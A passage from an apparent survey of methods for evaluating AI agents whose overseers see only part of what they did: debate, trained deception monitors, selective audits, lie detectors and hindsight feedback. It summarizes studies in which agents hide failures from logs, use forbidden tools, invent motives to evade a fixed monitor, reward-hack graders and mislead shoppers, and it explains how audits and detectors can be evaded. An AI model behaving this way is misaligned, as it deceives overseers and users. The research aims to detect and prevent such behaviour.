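Organizing the record is more promising when the reader is a language model. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that groups scattered evidence by activity, links related activities, and keeps a pointer to each source. In one of their tests, a software project had been changed so that it no longer matched its documentation, for instance by scoring answers on similarity instead of an exact match, but still passed all its existing tests. Eight models looked for decisions that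 a user should check. In most settings, the models found more of these decisions and located the evidence better with the organized version than with the original material. Sun and colleagues illustrate the benefit to people with five case studies, but they measured it only in models.

### When showing less helps

A shorter record can sometimes serve a person better than a complete one. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an ideal assistant would ever reduce what a person sees. This assistant wants whatever the person wants but has to learn what that is.

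They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, but not the other way round. For example, a log with error messages is more informative than the same log without them, because someone could delete the messages from the first log but could not recover them from the second.

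In one of their examples, which resembles the installer, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant first switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. It benefits only from what the person does with the information, whereas an agent trained on ratings benefits from the rating itself.

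Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing that the person can't see and the person responds optimally. Outside those conditions, they find several reasons why even a perfectly loyal assistant might:

- It knows something it has no way to say. A person wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with their other software. By removing the incompatible versions from the list, it steers the person to one that works.
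- It needs to learn what the person wants. The person is choosing between two similar computers, which reveals nothing about the preference that matters for later jobs. The assistant makes one of them look like a different type and watches what the person picks.
- The person makes mistakes. Of two options for a command, one is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact value, and a short summary says only which option is better. A person who chooses by the sigmoid rule with β = 1 gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because with the manual they often choose wrongly when the difference is small.

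The assistant doesn't need to hide incompatible versions or stage a choice if it and the person can tell each other what they know and want. Emmons and colleagues add that, in practice, communication takes time and the two may misunderstand each other. Better communication doesn't remove the third reason, since the person in that example errs even when nobody has private information.

These results show that a developer can reasonably give evaluators a summary, provided that whatever writes it gains nothing from a high rating, which rules out an agent summarizing its own work. The results don't justify an agent hiding failures from its evaluator. The shortened list of versions helps even a person who takes it at face value, but a log that shows no errors after a failure misleads anyone who doesn't already know that the agent hides them.

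### Critics, advisers and debaters

An assistant can also explain the record or argue about it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people at criticizing AI output in 2024, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. At Google DeepMind, they tested nine forms of AI help on people who checked sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot.

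The AI helper searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The main results cover 280 sentences on which its confidence was low and its verdicts were right about 60% of the time. People without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help produced a significant gain, including a single-round debate that showed two opposing arguments side by side. When people saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did much better on sentences it had judged correctly and much worse on the rest.

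The benefit also depended on the evaluators' experience. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people again after they had more practice, seeing the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the full output with the verdict and confidence lowered it.

Longer debates have done better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds and answered the participant's questions. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) ran similar experiments with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5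 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

| Help given to human evaluators | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% | 60.0% |
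| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both studies found that debate helps and a single adviser doesn't. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was clear for participants with mainstream views on COVID-19, but not statistically significant for skeptics. Some of the 16-point gain in the newer study may be chance, because the debate group happened to start 10 points below the group with a single adviser. The resulting accuracy of 57.6% is also still close to the 50% that guessing would achieve. Combining several people's answers after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. The DeepMind study may have found no benefit because it used a single round, or because the helper had less information about the chosen sentences than the people it was helping.

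A single biased adviser can also do harm. Rahman and colleagues ran 140 sessions in which a participant started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one. Participants kept the right answer in only 49.3% of these sessions. An agent that explains its own work to its evaluator is in the same position as this adviser.

Many developers now use language models as evaluators, and debate helps them less reliably. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

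Training is a harder test because the agent adapts to whatever the evaluator overlooks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the evaluator. With the evaluator alone, rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With debate, the trained model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong and earned whatever reward the solver lost. The evaluator then stayed accurate for much longer. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

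The critic could exploit the evaluator too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the evaluator favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalizing critiques over a limit of at most 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They think debate training without such limits would probably produce a critic that manipulates the evaluator.

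All of these experiments used questions with a factual answer. A debater that knows the answer can argue for it, but can't expose a hidden failure it never learned about. A monitor of an agent needs the full record of the agent's actions, whereas the critic in the mathematics experiment saw only the finished solution.

### A monitor that reads the whole record

Li and colleagues, whose search agents learned to use a forbidden tool in almost every case, designed their remedy around such a monitor. They treat oversight as a game:

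1. The agent completes a task and earns R_obs(o), the reward from an evaluator who sees only the observation o.
2. The monitor reads the full trajectory as well as o. It either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none.
3. A verifier, which training never changes, checks the monitor's report and gives it a score V.

An ideal verifier gives +c for exposing a real deception and 0 for correctly reporting none. It gives −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. The monitor's payoff is V, so it gains by finding deceptions that it can prove. The agent's payoff is

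R_obs(o) − λ · V,

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

The game's solution is an equilibrium in which the monitor gives the best report it can on every trajectory, including ones the agent never produces, and the agent chooses the policy that does best against this monitor. Li and colleagues prove that every finite version of the game has such an equilibrium. They also prove that the agent doesn't deceive in any such equilibrium if some truly optimal policy is honest, the verifier is perfect, and the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from the evaluator's misjudgment. This gain is how much more the evaluator overrates the deceptive policy than the honest one.

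When the installer has even odds and the evaluator is 50% suspicious, the evaluator overrates hiding by 1.5 points on average and doesn't overrate logging. Half of all attempts end in a hidden failure, so the theorem requires a penalty of more than 3 points for each hidden failure. A penalty above 2 is enough, because hiding appears only 1 point better than logging. The theorem's threshold is higher because it doesn't account for hiding's real value, which is half a point less than logging's.

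The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its errors are small. Let ε be the largest difference, over all trajectories and reports, between the verifier's average score and the correct score. Suppose that under correct scoring, a correct report scores at least c more than an incorrect one on the same trajectory. Errors can lower the correct report's score by up to ε and raise the incorrect report's score by up to ε, which leaves a lead of at least c − 2ε. The monitor therefore still does best by reporting truthfully if ε is below c/2. The penalties must also be large enough to deter deception despite the errors.

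The theorem rules out deception but not overjustification. The monitor changes the agent's reward but not what the evaluator sees, so when an installation will probably fail, a suspicious evaluator still rates quitting below a pointless attempt that logs errors. The agent makes the attempt and hides nothing, so the monitor has nothing to report. The extra line in the log solves this problem if the evaluator understands it.

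### What the experiments measured

The monitor must quote the behavior it flags, quote the evidence, and explain in one sentence why the evidence shows dishonesty. A program checks that both quotations appear in the record. The verifier, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, then judges whether they support the accusation. Only accusations that the verifier upholds reduce the agent's reward. Training updates the monitor several times for each update of the agent, so that the monitor can keep up with new forms of deception.

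The researchers started with agents that had already learned to deceive. They compared their method with five alternatives: further training for task success alone, added training on general helpfulness and safety, a fixed external monitor, an agent that watches its own reasoning, and their own method without training the monitor. They report improvements over the strongest alternative of 26.0, 15.3 and 39.8 percentage points, averaged over three small models. In the table, each pair gives the best alternative first and the new method second.

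| Measure in Li and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | 60.4% → 6.3% | 22.4% → 9.4% | 18.1% → 7.2% | 26.0 points |
| Questions answered correctly without the forbidden tool | 21.3% → 38.2% | 27.6% → 46.8% | 37.6% → 47.4% | 15.3 points |
| Web-shop tasks completed without restricted tools | 17.2% → 67.2% | 15.6% → 79.7% | 80.5% → 85.9% | 39.8 points |

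Much of the average difference comes from the smaller models. For Qwen3-8B, the differences are 10.9, 9.8 and 5.4 points. On the last two measures, the best alternative was the same method with an untrained monitor. The role-play figures also vary widely. Even so, the new method came first in all nine comparisons and almost eliminated the use of forbidden tools.

Training the monitor seems to matter because agents learn to get around a fixed one. In role-play, deception under the fixed external monitor fell at first and then rose sharply. Some agents invented respectable motives, and others admitted a mistake but presented deliberate wrongdoing as an accident. A 3-billion-parameter monitor, trained the same way, supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent about as well as a monitor of the agent's size.

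The evidence that the verifier meets the theorem's condition is weaker. Li and colleagues report an error of 0.176c for their main verifier, below the limit of c/2. But they calculated it from average error rates, chiefly the 8.8% of valid accusations that the verifier rejected, while the theorem concerns the worst case. Wrongly rejecting an accusation changes its score by 2c, so the verifier must uphold valid accusations more than 75% of the time on every trajectory. A verifier with a low average error could still reject every accusation about one unusual kind of deception. The monitor would then gain nothing by reporting that kind, so the agent could safely use it.

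The tasks also made violations easier to detect, because using a forbidden tool leaves an explicit entry in the record. A subtle flaw in a long program would be much harder for both the monitor and the verifier to recognize.

### Could a monitor replace a belief model?

Li and colleagues present their method as an alternative to belief models, which they criticize for needing a list of possible beliefs written by hand. Their monitor writes its accusations in ordinary language and doesn't need such a list.

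A defender of belief models could reply that Lang and Forré's reward probe, though untested, doesn't need an explicit belief model either. The monitor also needs its own specification, because its instructions define what counts as dishonest and exclude poor work that isn't misleading. An agent that delivers insecure code in the honest belief that it is secure would therefore pass the monitor. A belief-aware learner with information about the flaw would deduct what the evaluator would have deducted had they known about it.

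The two methods also overlap. The penalty has to exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's misjudgment, and calculating that gain requires knowing what the evaluator believes. When task rewards lie between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues avoid the calculation by making the penalty for a clear deception larger than any possible reward. This is simpler than estimating beliefs and probably safer, but honest agents lose a lot when a false accusation is upheld. Their verifier upheld about 2% of invalid accusations.

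If an agent hides what it did, the monitor is currently more practical than belief-aware inference, which has only worked on toy examples with known beliefs. The monitor has worked in training, but it doesn't help a developer learn how much evaluators care about different outcomes or fix ratings that are too low.

### Failures that never reach the record

Monitors, debaters and careful readers can't report what the record omits. The record can also be wrong. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that three items had been added to a shopping cart, but the cart in the browser contained two. The agent had written the log itself, so a more detailed version might have repeated the mistake.

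A record with gaps can be worse than a short one if evaluators think it is complete. Suppose the installer's new log line appears after ordinary failures, but not when the agent runs the installation through its own script. Evaluators have come to expect the line after every failure, so they now give a log without it a rating of 1 instead of −2. With even odds of success, hiding failures through the script appears to earn 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · 1 = 6 points, compared with 4.5 before the developer added the line. The agent therefore has more to gain from finding the gap than it had from hiding errors before the change. To prevent this, the developer has to collect the record in a way the agent can't influence, and tell evaluators which actions the record doesn't cover.

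## Checking selected cases in full

A full check of an agent's work can take an expert hours, so developers can rarely check every episode this way. Under selective querying, evaluators rate most episodes from a quick partial view and a few after establishing what actually happened. Lang and colleagues mention such a mixture as an alternative to modeling evaluators' beliefs. For it to work, the full checks must be reliable and must include the episodes where the partial view misleads.

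A developer can choose those episodes in four main ways:

- At random, so that every episode has the same chance of a check, whatever it looks like.
- By the evaluator's uncertainty. Evaluators ask for a check when they aren't sure what happened, or the developer notices that they hesitate or contradict themselves.
- By the reward model's uncertainty. The developer fits several reward models to the same ratings and checks the episodes on which they disagree most.
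- With a detector, a program that looks for signs of deception and flags suspicious episodes.

### Uncertainty and confident mistakes

It seems sensible to check uncertain cases, since a check has most to teach an evaluator who doesn't know what happened. But an evaluator who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for one. In the installer example, p_H is the evaluator's probability that a quiet log hides a failure. The standard measure of their uncertainty is

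−p_H · log₂ p_H − (1 − p_H) · log₂(1 − p_H),

which is measured in bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p_H is 0.5, and is only about 0.29 bits when p_H is 0.05. Yet hiding pays most in the second case. The trusting evaluator rates a quiet log 4.7 points above a visible failure, and the undecided one rates it only 2 points above.

The measure also can't distinguish trust from suspicion. An evaluator who is 20% suspicious and one who is 80% suspicious are equally uncertain, at 0.72 bits, but the agent gains 3.8 points by hiding a failure from the first and 0.2 by hiding it from the second. Suppose an agent can hide failures in two ways, one that leaves a log evaluators are 50% suspicious of and one that leaves a log they are 5% suspicious of. A developer who always checks the most uncertain cases will check only the first kind of log, and the agent will learn to leave the second.

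Selecting cases where reward models disagree has the same weakness, because models fitted to the same mistaken ratings tend to make the same mistake. It may not help much with ordinary human inconsistency either. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests this rule mainly on simulated evaluators who always choose the better option. With crowdsourced human labels, none of the methods learned the reward better using this rule than using comparisons chosen at random.

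One possible remedy is to disregard confidence that has no good basis. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to another person. The usual method then starts with a misleading estimate of how much that distance matters, and uses its first questions to correct it. The robot in the paper works out from the demonstrations which features the demonstrator neglected, and discards what it had inferred about them. It is then most uncertain about those features, so it asks about them.

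In simulations, this robot did 13.0% better than the usual method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In a study of 12 people, the robot also learned more when it told them which feature to pay attention to. That study didn't test whether the robot could find neglected features itself, because the researchers gave it the correct list. In the simulations, wrongly treating a feature as neglected made the results worse until new answers replaced the discarded information.

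A developer could apply the same idea to logs by ignoring evaluators' confidence about anything the log can't show. A quiet log would then count as highly uncertain even if evaluators were 95% sure it was harmless. The developer would need to know what the log leaves out, but not what evaluators believe about the missing parts.

### Many cheap ratings or a few good ones

The developer also has to decide how many full checks to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this on questions with two possible answers. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, produced by a small language model, at 10 cents. A larger model learned from the weak labels first and then from the correct ones. They tried different mixtures at each budget:

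| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a small budget, because a handful of correct labels isn't enough to train a model to do the task. A mixture worked best on a medium budget, and buying only correct labels worked best on a large one. At $257, buying correct labels for the questions where the model's predictions were least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. It made no difference at larger budgets. Larger models needed fewer correct labels because they had already learned more about the task.

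These results probably make cheap ratings look better than they are for training agents. The weak labels helped because they were right often enough to guide the model correctly, but a misled evaluator's ratings of hidden failures are not. The questions also did not change during training, whereas an agent learns to produce more of whatever the cheap ratings overvalue. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts.

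### Choosing whom to ask

Evaluators differ in price and skill, so a developer can also choose who does the rating. In Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues' *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), an agent repeatedly decides whether to act or to pay an evaluator to compare two outcomes. The evaluators have the same values but differ in their fees and their reliability, β. The agent plans several steps ahead and asks only when the answer is likely to improve its later choices by more than the fee.

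In one test, the agent recommended conferences to a student and could consult three simulated professors. One answered at random, one almost at random, and one was nearly always right. Over 20 versions of the problem, the agent earned more reward and estimated the student's interests more accurately than agents that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. If it could choose when to ask but not which professor to ask, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

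The most reliable evaluator isn't always the most informative. Someone who never errs reveals only which of two options is better, while a less reliable evaluator's error rate shows how far apart the options are. An earlier paper, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), assumed that the developer knows each evaluator's reliability in advance. Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate reliability from the evaluators' answers.

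This approach assumes that evaluators err only at random. With β = 1, an evaluator who is 5% suspicious prefers a quiet log to a visible failure 99% of the time, which makes the evaluator look reliable. But if the log hides a failure, the evaluator is choosing an outcome worth −5 over one worth −4. Fitting that preference to the true values would require a β of −4.7. Freedman and colleagues don't allow β to fall below zero, so the closest fit in their model is an evaluator who chooses at random. So a developer also has to consider what each evaluator can see and understand. The developer can use episodes where it is known what the AI did to find out which evaluators are easily fooled.

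### How often a hidden failure must be checked

Full checks can also deter an agent from hiding failures. Suppose that each hidden failure has a probability c of a full check, which simply replaces the evaluator's rating with the true value of −5. Otherwise the rating is 1 − 6p_H, as before. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding stops paying when

c · (−5) + (1 − c) · (1 − 6p_H) < −4, that is, when c > (5 − 6p_H) / (6 − 6p_H).

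If the evaluator is 5% suspicious, the developer must check about 82% of hidden failures. At 50% suspicion, the developer must check 67%, which is also how often such an evaluator would have to notice a failure line in a long log. Because a hidden failure looks just like quitting, the developer has to check the same share of all quiet logs, so the checking is barely selective.

A penalty makes deterrence much cheaper. If the developer subtracts a further F points whenever a check uncovers a hidden failure, the required rate falls to

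c > (5 − 6p_H) / (6 − 6p_H + F).

| Evaluator's suspicion p_H | Uncertainty | Gain from hiding a failure | Checks needed without a penalty | Checks needed with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 4.7 | 82% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 3.8 | 79% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 2.0 | 67% | 3.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.2 | 17% | 0.4% |

Once the agent has learned to log its errors, logs with no reported errors become rarer, so checking them takes less work. But the developer has to keep checking the same share of those logs, or the agent will again get more reward by hiding errors.

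### What a heavy penalty risks

A large penalty also makes mistaken checks more harmful. Suppose an installation succeeds 30% of the time. Quitting is worth 1 and installing with errors logged is worth 0.3 · 11 − 0.7 · 4 = 0.5, so the agent should quit. The evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a quiet log hides a failure, and the developer checks 10% of quiet logs and subtracts 50 points for a hidden failure. If the checks never err, quitting earns 0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.73 on average, and the agent quits. But if one check in 20 mistakes quitting for a hidden failure, the average falls by 0.1 · 0.05 · 56 = 0.28, to 0.45. This is less than the 0.5 from installing with errors logged, so the agent attempts the installation to avoid a false accusation, which is a new source of overjustification.

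False accusations can also remove the incentive to be honest. In their experiments with a trained monitor, Li and colleagues tried a simplified verifier that upheld more than 97% of valid accusations but also 51% of invalid ones. The search agent kept using the forbidden tool in almost every case and never answered correctly without it, probably because it had little to gain from honesty if it would often be penalized anyway.

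A check can also miss a hidden failure, in which case the evaluator concludes that the agent quit and raises the rating from 0.7 to 1. If checks recognize only half of hidden failures, the developer has to check 17% of quiet logs instead of 8.4%.

Experiments don't support another implication of the formula, that a developer could make checks as rare as they like by raising the penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models against a reward model and used two stronger reward models for the full checks. A check replaced the response's reward with the stronger models' score and applied a penalty if the original reward had been much too high. The researchers varied the probability of a check and the size of the penalty while keeping their product constant. Rare checks with large penalties were barely better than no checks, although in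 a simple economic model all of these combinations should deter equally well. Raising the probability from 2% to 20%, with correspondingly smaller penalties, improved the model's win rate with independent AI judges by about 4 percentage points.

Some training methods also limit the effect of a large penalty. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model produces several responses to the same task, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Many versions divide each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. A large penalty for one response also increases the spread, so beyond a certain point, enlarging the penalty further has almost no effect. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the result for a group of four cheating responses and four honest failures. Without checks, training pushes toward cheating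 with a strength of 0.468, and checking every response that passes reverses that push. Checking 28% of passing responses, with a larger penalty to compensate, leaves an average push toward cheating of 0.016, so training hardly discourages cheating.

### Checking where cheating pays most

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* proposes choosing cases by how much an undetected cheat would gain. The researchers trained models on tasks with an easy-to-run automatic test that a response can pass without solving the problem, and a second test that takes more resources but shows whether the response solved it. In GRPO, a passing response gains most when few others in its group pass. The researchers therefore ran the second test first on the groups with the fewest passing responses, and continued until they had checked a fixed share of all passing responses.

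The experiments started with a model that cheated in about a quarter of its responses to programming problems. When the selective rule was used to check a third of passing responses, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. Choosing groups at random, with the same penalty and the same share of passing responses checked, left cheating at 36–52% late in training. It also required about twice as many checks, because the number of passing responses stayed high. In a second environment, the selective rule came within about two percentage points of the accuracy from checking everything, with 28% as many checks.

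The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of cases. A passing program earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If every passing response in a group is a cheat, lowering them all to 0.5 makes the scores equal, and the model learns nothing from that group. The researchers instead reversed the push toward cheating by giving detected cheats −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. When detected cheats received only 0.5, checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random groups. This approach assumes that the expensive test is reliable and that the model can't influence its errors.

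Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that each targeted check was about as useful as a random one when they checked responses that the main reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. They also found slightly more responses than expected just below the threshold for a check, a first sign that the model was adapting to a predictable rule. Their rule was based on disagreement between the reward models, while the rule that worked in the other study was based on how much a cheat would gain. The two studies also used different tasks and checks, so they don't settle when targeting helps.

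Checks can also come too late if they cover only the agent's current behavior. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), experts label selected outputs, and the developer uses the labels to correct an automatic judge before training the model against it. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, labels for the model's current outputs didn't stop it from exploiting the judge. Labels for a broader set, chosen to include outputs that training might lead to, reduced the exploitation.

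Developers already use full checks in large training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes an AI grader that gives a reward of zero to any episode in which it confirms cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of episodes throughout training, although this figure excludes any cheating the grader missed.

### Letting a detector choose the cases

A lie detector that reads a model's activations could help experts focus on the responses most likely to deceive, but training might teach the model to evade the detector rather than to be honest. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which happens.

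They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. A deceptive answer contradicts information that the model has in its prompt. The procedure had three steps:

1. Train a detector on 5% of the examples, with correct labels that stand for expensive expert judgments.
2. Run the detector on the remaining examples. A simulated evaluator values a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the detector misses at 2, and a lie that it catches at −1. The evaluator therefore prefers a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time.
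3. Train a language model on the resulting preferences.

They compared GRPO, under which the model can discover new answers that score well, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answers. Three of the trained models illustrate the results:

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labeling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
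| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. Below that threshold, the trained models deceived in more than 85% of their answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of the deception. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

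The strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model also mattered. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training on fixed examples, a strong penalty for drifting from a trusted honest model, and a separate monitor that developers keep out of training.

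As with the reporter for the vault, the average detection rate is misleading. If every lie had the same chance t of being caught, lying would earn 2 · (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average, which is less than the 1 point for telling the truth once t exceeds one third. Yet the models trained with GRPO mostly lied even when the detector caught two thirds of lies, because training favored the lies the detector missed. The calculation for hidden failures likewise assumes that each one is equally likely to be checked, which is true if the checks are random but not if a detector chooses them.

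The experiment used one dataset, simulated evaluators, and models already trained for honesty, so the exact thresholds will probably differ elsewhere. More capable models may make detectors more accurate, but their reward models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model with GRPO, deception was generally higher at the same detection rate.

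Still, Cundy and Gleave found that, if the model doesn't adapt, training an honest model takes fewer expert labels when a detector chooses the cases for experts to check than when cases are chosen at random. A developer could use a detector to choose most of the cases and also check a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how much deception it misses. That sample has to be large to reveal rare deception. For example, if 300 random checks find none, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged cases are deceptive.

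## Rewarding outcomes measured later

A full check needs someone who can work out what the AI did. Waiting can be easier, because bad work often causes problems that anyone would notice. For example, a shopper finds that a new television lacks a feature, or a program crashes while someone is using it. A developer can therefore use hindsight feedback, which is a rating collected after the consequences have appeared or after a simulator has predicted them.

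### Foresight and hindsight value

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues study chatbots that advise people on a decision, such as which television to buy. Good advice pays off after the conversation, when the person acts on it, so an evaluator who rates the conversation as soon as it ends has to predict the result. The paper distinguishes two values:

- The **foresight value** is the value that the evaluator expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
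- The **hindsight value** is the average value of the outcomes that a separate simulator produces for the person's decision.

Let a be the decision and G(s, a) its value if the facts are s. B(s | o) is again the evaluator's belief, where o is now the conversation, and W(s) is the probability that the simulator gives to s. Then

foresight value = the sum, over all s, of B(s | o) · G(s, a),

hindsight value = the sum, over all s, of W(s) · G(s, a).

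The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing either the decision or the belief, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing the decision.

In one of the paper's examples, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did. Liang and colleagues assign a score of −1 if the shopper buys something that fails the requirement, and 0 if the shopper buys nothing. If the purchase is suitable, the score is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scores 1.

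Suppose the false claim makes the shopper 95% sure that the cheaper of the two televisions is suitable. Buying it then has a foresight value of 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · (−1) = 0.9, while honest advice leads to no purchase and scores 0. Suppose also that a poor simulator gives this television a 30% chance of being suitable. Buying it then has a hindsight value of 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · (−1) = −0.4, so honest advice scores higher even though the simulator is wrong. The chatbot's claims cannot change the 30%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the outcomes come from its own imperfect model of the world.

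The simulator's errors still matter. If it gave the television a 60% chance, buying it would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and training would reward the chatbot for selling it, including by lying to the shopper. Hindsight feedback removes the reward for raising expectations but still rewards steering people toward whatever the simulator overrates.

### How independent the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the simulator independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. That is enough only if the simulator also starts from facts that the AI can't alter. In the shopping experiments, those facts came from a table of product features that the chatbot could read but not edit. But an agent that operates a computer can change almost anything a simulator might read.

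In the installer example, a simulator that reads only the log has the same information as the evaluator, so the agent learns to hide failures unless the simulator's estimated probability that a quiet log hides a failure is above the same threshold of 5/6. A simulator that could inspect the computer itself would do better.

The evaluator also has to learn enough about the outcome. In most of the experiments, evaluators saw the conversation and then learned only whether the product they had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, and they report a case where it failed. A shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, A for $950 and B for $770, but the chatbot said only A did. The shopper bought A and found its racks were adjustable. The purchase scored 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1, but the shopper never learned that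 B's racks were adjustable too, so the outcome didn't expose the false statement.

### Experiments with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues built three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each task offered three options, each with a price and eight features that the chatbot could see and the customer couldn't. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 of these choices in each setting for training.

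They trained some chatbots with DPO and others with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model keeps producing new answers and the learned reward is used to score them. The table shows results for the smaller chatbot in the marketplace. Satisfaction and true utility both use a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training in *RLHS* | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
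| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. Yet they were almost perfectly satisfied when the conversation ended. Hindsight feedback made the average purchase worth slightly more than buying nothing. It still worked when the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter base model replaced the larger simulator (last row), although the base model predicted outcomes less accurately. The other two settings showed the same pattern.

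The effect extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

### A study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping tasks with a stated requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

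| Measure in *RLHS* | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
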